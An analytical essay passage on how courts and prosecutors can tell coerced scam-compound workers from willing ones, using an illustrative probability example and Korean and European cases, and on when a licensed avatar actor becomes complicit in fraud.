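It is difficult to distinguish coerced workers from willing ones. Criminal groups recruit victims abroad through fraudulent job adverts and often target young adults with IT skills, according to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (2026), an intergovernmental body. Workers who accepted such a job can still be trafficking victims, even if they received a salary. By contrast, some applicants on the channels that FrankonFraud follows say they do not want to work "inside" a compound, apparently so they can come and go. One victim told WIRED that it was hard to tell whether the models worked voluntarily, because they too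 suffered beatings and sexual harassment.

A missing passport can be weak evidence of coercion, because bosses may take willing workers' passports too. Suppose, with invented figures, that they take the passports of 90% of coerced workers and 60% of willing ones. If a worker is equally likely to belong to either group, a missing passport raises the probability of coercion only from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that 30% of coerced workers and 3% of willing ones try to escape. Proof that a worker tried then raises the probability from 50% to 91%. If the worker did not try, it falls only to 42%, so a court should give little weight to a worker's failure to run.

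What a worker knows, and whether they are free to leave, can also change during the job. Someone might arrive believing the work is customer service, discover the fraud after a month, and stay because other jobs are scarce. If the bosses then lock the doors, the later calls are forced even though some of the earlier ones were not. A worker who was forced at first might also later carry on willingly. Prosecutors should therefore date the job advert, the first sign that the worker knew about the fraud, the loss of their passport and any threats, and judge each group of calls separately. In England, someone who knowingly joined a violent gang may also lose the ordinary defence of duress, because they should have expected threats.

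People who worked under harsh conditions can still be convicted. Asia Economy reports that a Busan court sentenced three Koreans to between 28 and 38 months for romance-scam work in Cambodia, where staff worked 12 hours a day under armed guard. Guards may protect a site from outsiders as well as confine its staff, so their presence alone does not show that the verdict was wrong. Financial News (2026) reports that prosecutors in another Korean case also charged several members of a scam ring with assaulting people who tried to leave. The same organisation may therefore contain both offenders and captives.

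Some defendants will invent a story of coercion, and the people they defrauded deserve to have it tested. Someone trained to recognise trafficking should assess the story before prosecutors bring a charge. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021, in a case against the United Kingdom, that prosecutors need such an assessment once there is a credible suspicion of trafficking. These assessments will be hard to arrange for the number of people now involved. Cambodia says more than 210,000 foreigners linked to scam operations have left since mid-2025, according to Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief* (2026), and thousands of people who escaped or were released remain stranded without passports, money or legal status.

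Treating accused workers fairly also helps investigators, who need insiders. Records like Koorimannil's could identify a compound's bosses, but a worker who expects prison for coming forward has reason to destroy them. On 3 December 2026 a Korean appeal court announced that it had upheld a sentence of six and a half years for a member of a Cambodian romance-scam ring who had asked for leniency after naming an accomplice, as reported by 이 (2026), in *[단독] “공범 이름 알렸다” 감형 주장했지만...100억원 로맨스스캠 조직원, 항소심서도 실형*. A court can reasonably refuse a willing offender a shorter sentence, but workers whom the gang forced to take part need a promise of protection before they speak.

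### The licensed actor

An avatar actor chose to record for a fee, as the hired model did, but like the adviser, they usually had no idea that a fraudster would use the result. Recording for Synthesia did not make Connor Yeates a propagandist, even though his avatar was used to promote Burkina Faso's military ruler. A licence that allows almost any use does not prove that the actor knew about a fraud, since honest companies also ask for broad terms. A list of banned uses helps the actor more, because it shows what they refused to take part in.

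A warning can change this, but only for what the actor does afterwards. Suppose an actor learns in March that a customer is using their avatar to sell a fake investment:

| What the actor does next | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Objects in writing and asks the company to suspend the customer | Very little risk |
| Does nothing, while the company keeps using footage from January | Normally no crime, because the actor gives no new help and usually has no legal duty to intervene |
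| Accepts a routine fee under the old licence | Still weak evidence of intent, but the fee may be criminal money if the actor knows that the fraud paid for it |
| Records new lines for the same customer | Strong evidence of knowingly helping the fraud |
| Joins a live call as the "broker" | Much the same as a willing face model |

The warning has to be about this particular customer, such as a link to the advert and an account name. A news report that scammers misuse avatars is too general. The actor should reply on the same day, keep the company's answer and refuse new work for that customer until the company has investigated. If a defrauded viewer later complains to the police, that correspondence will show when the actor found out and what they did.
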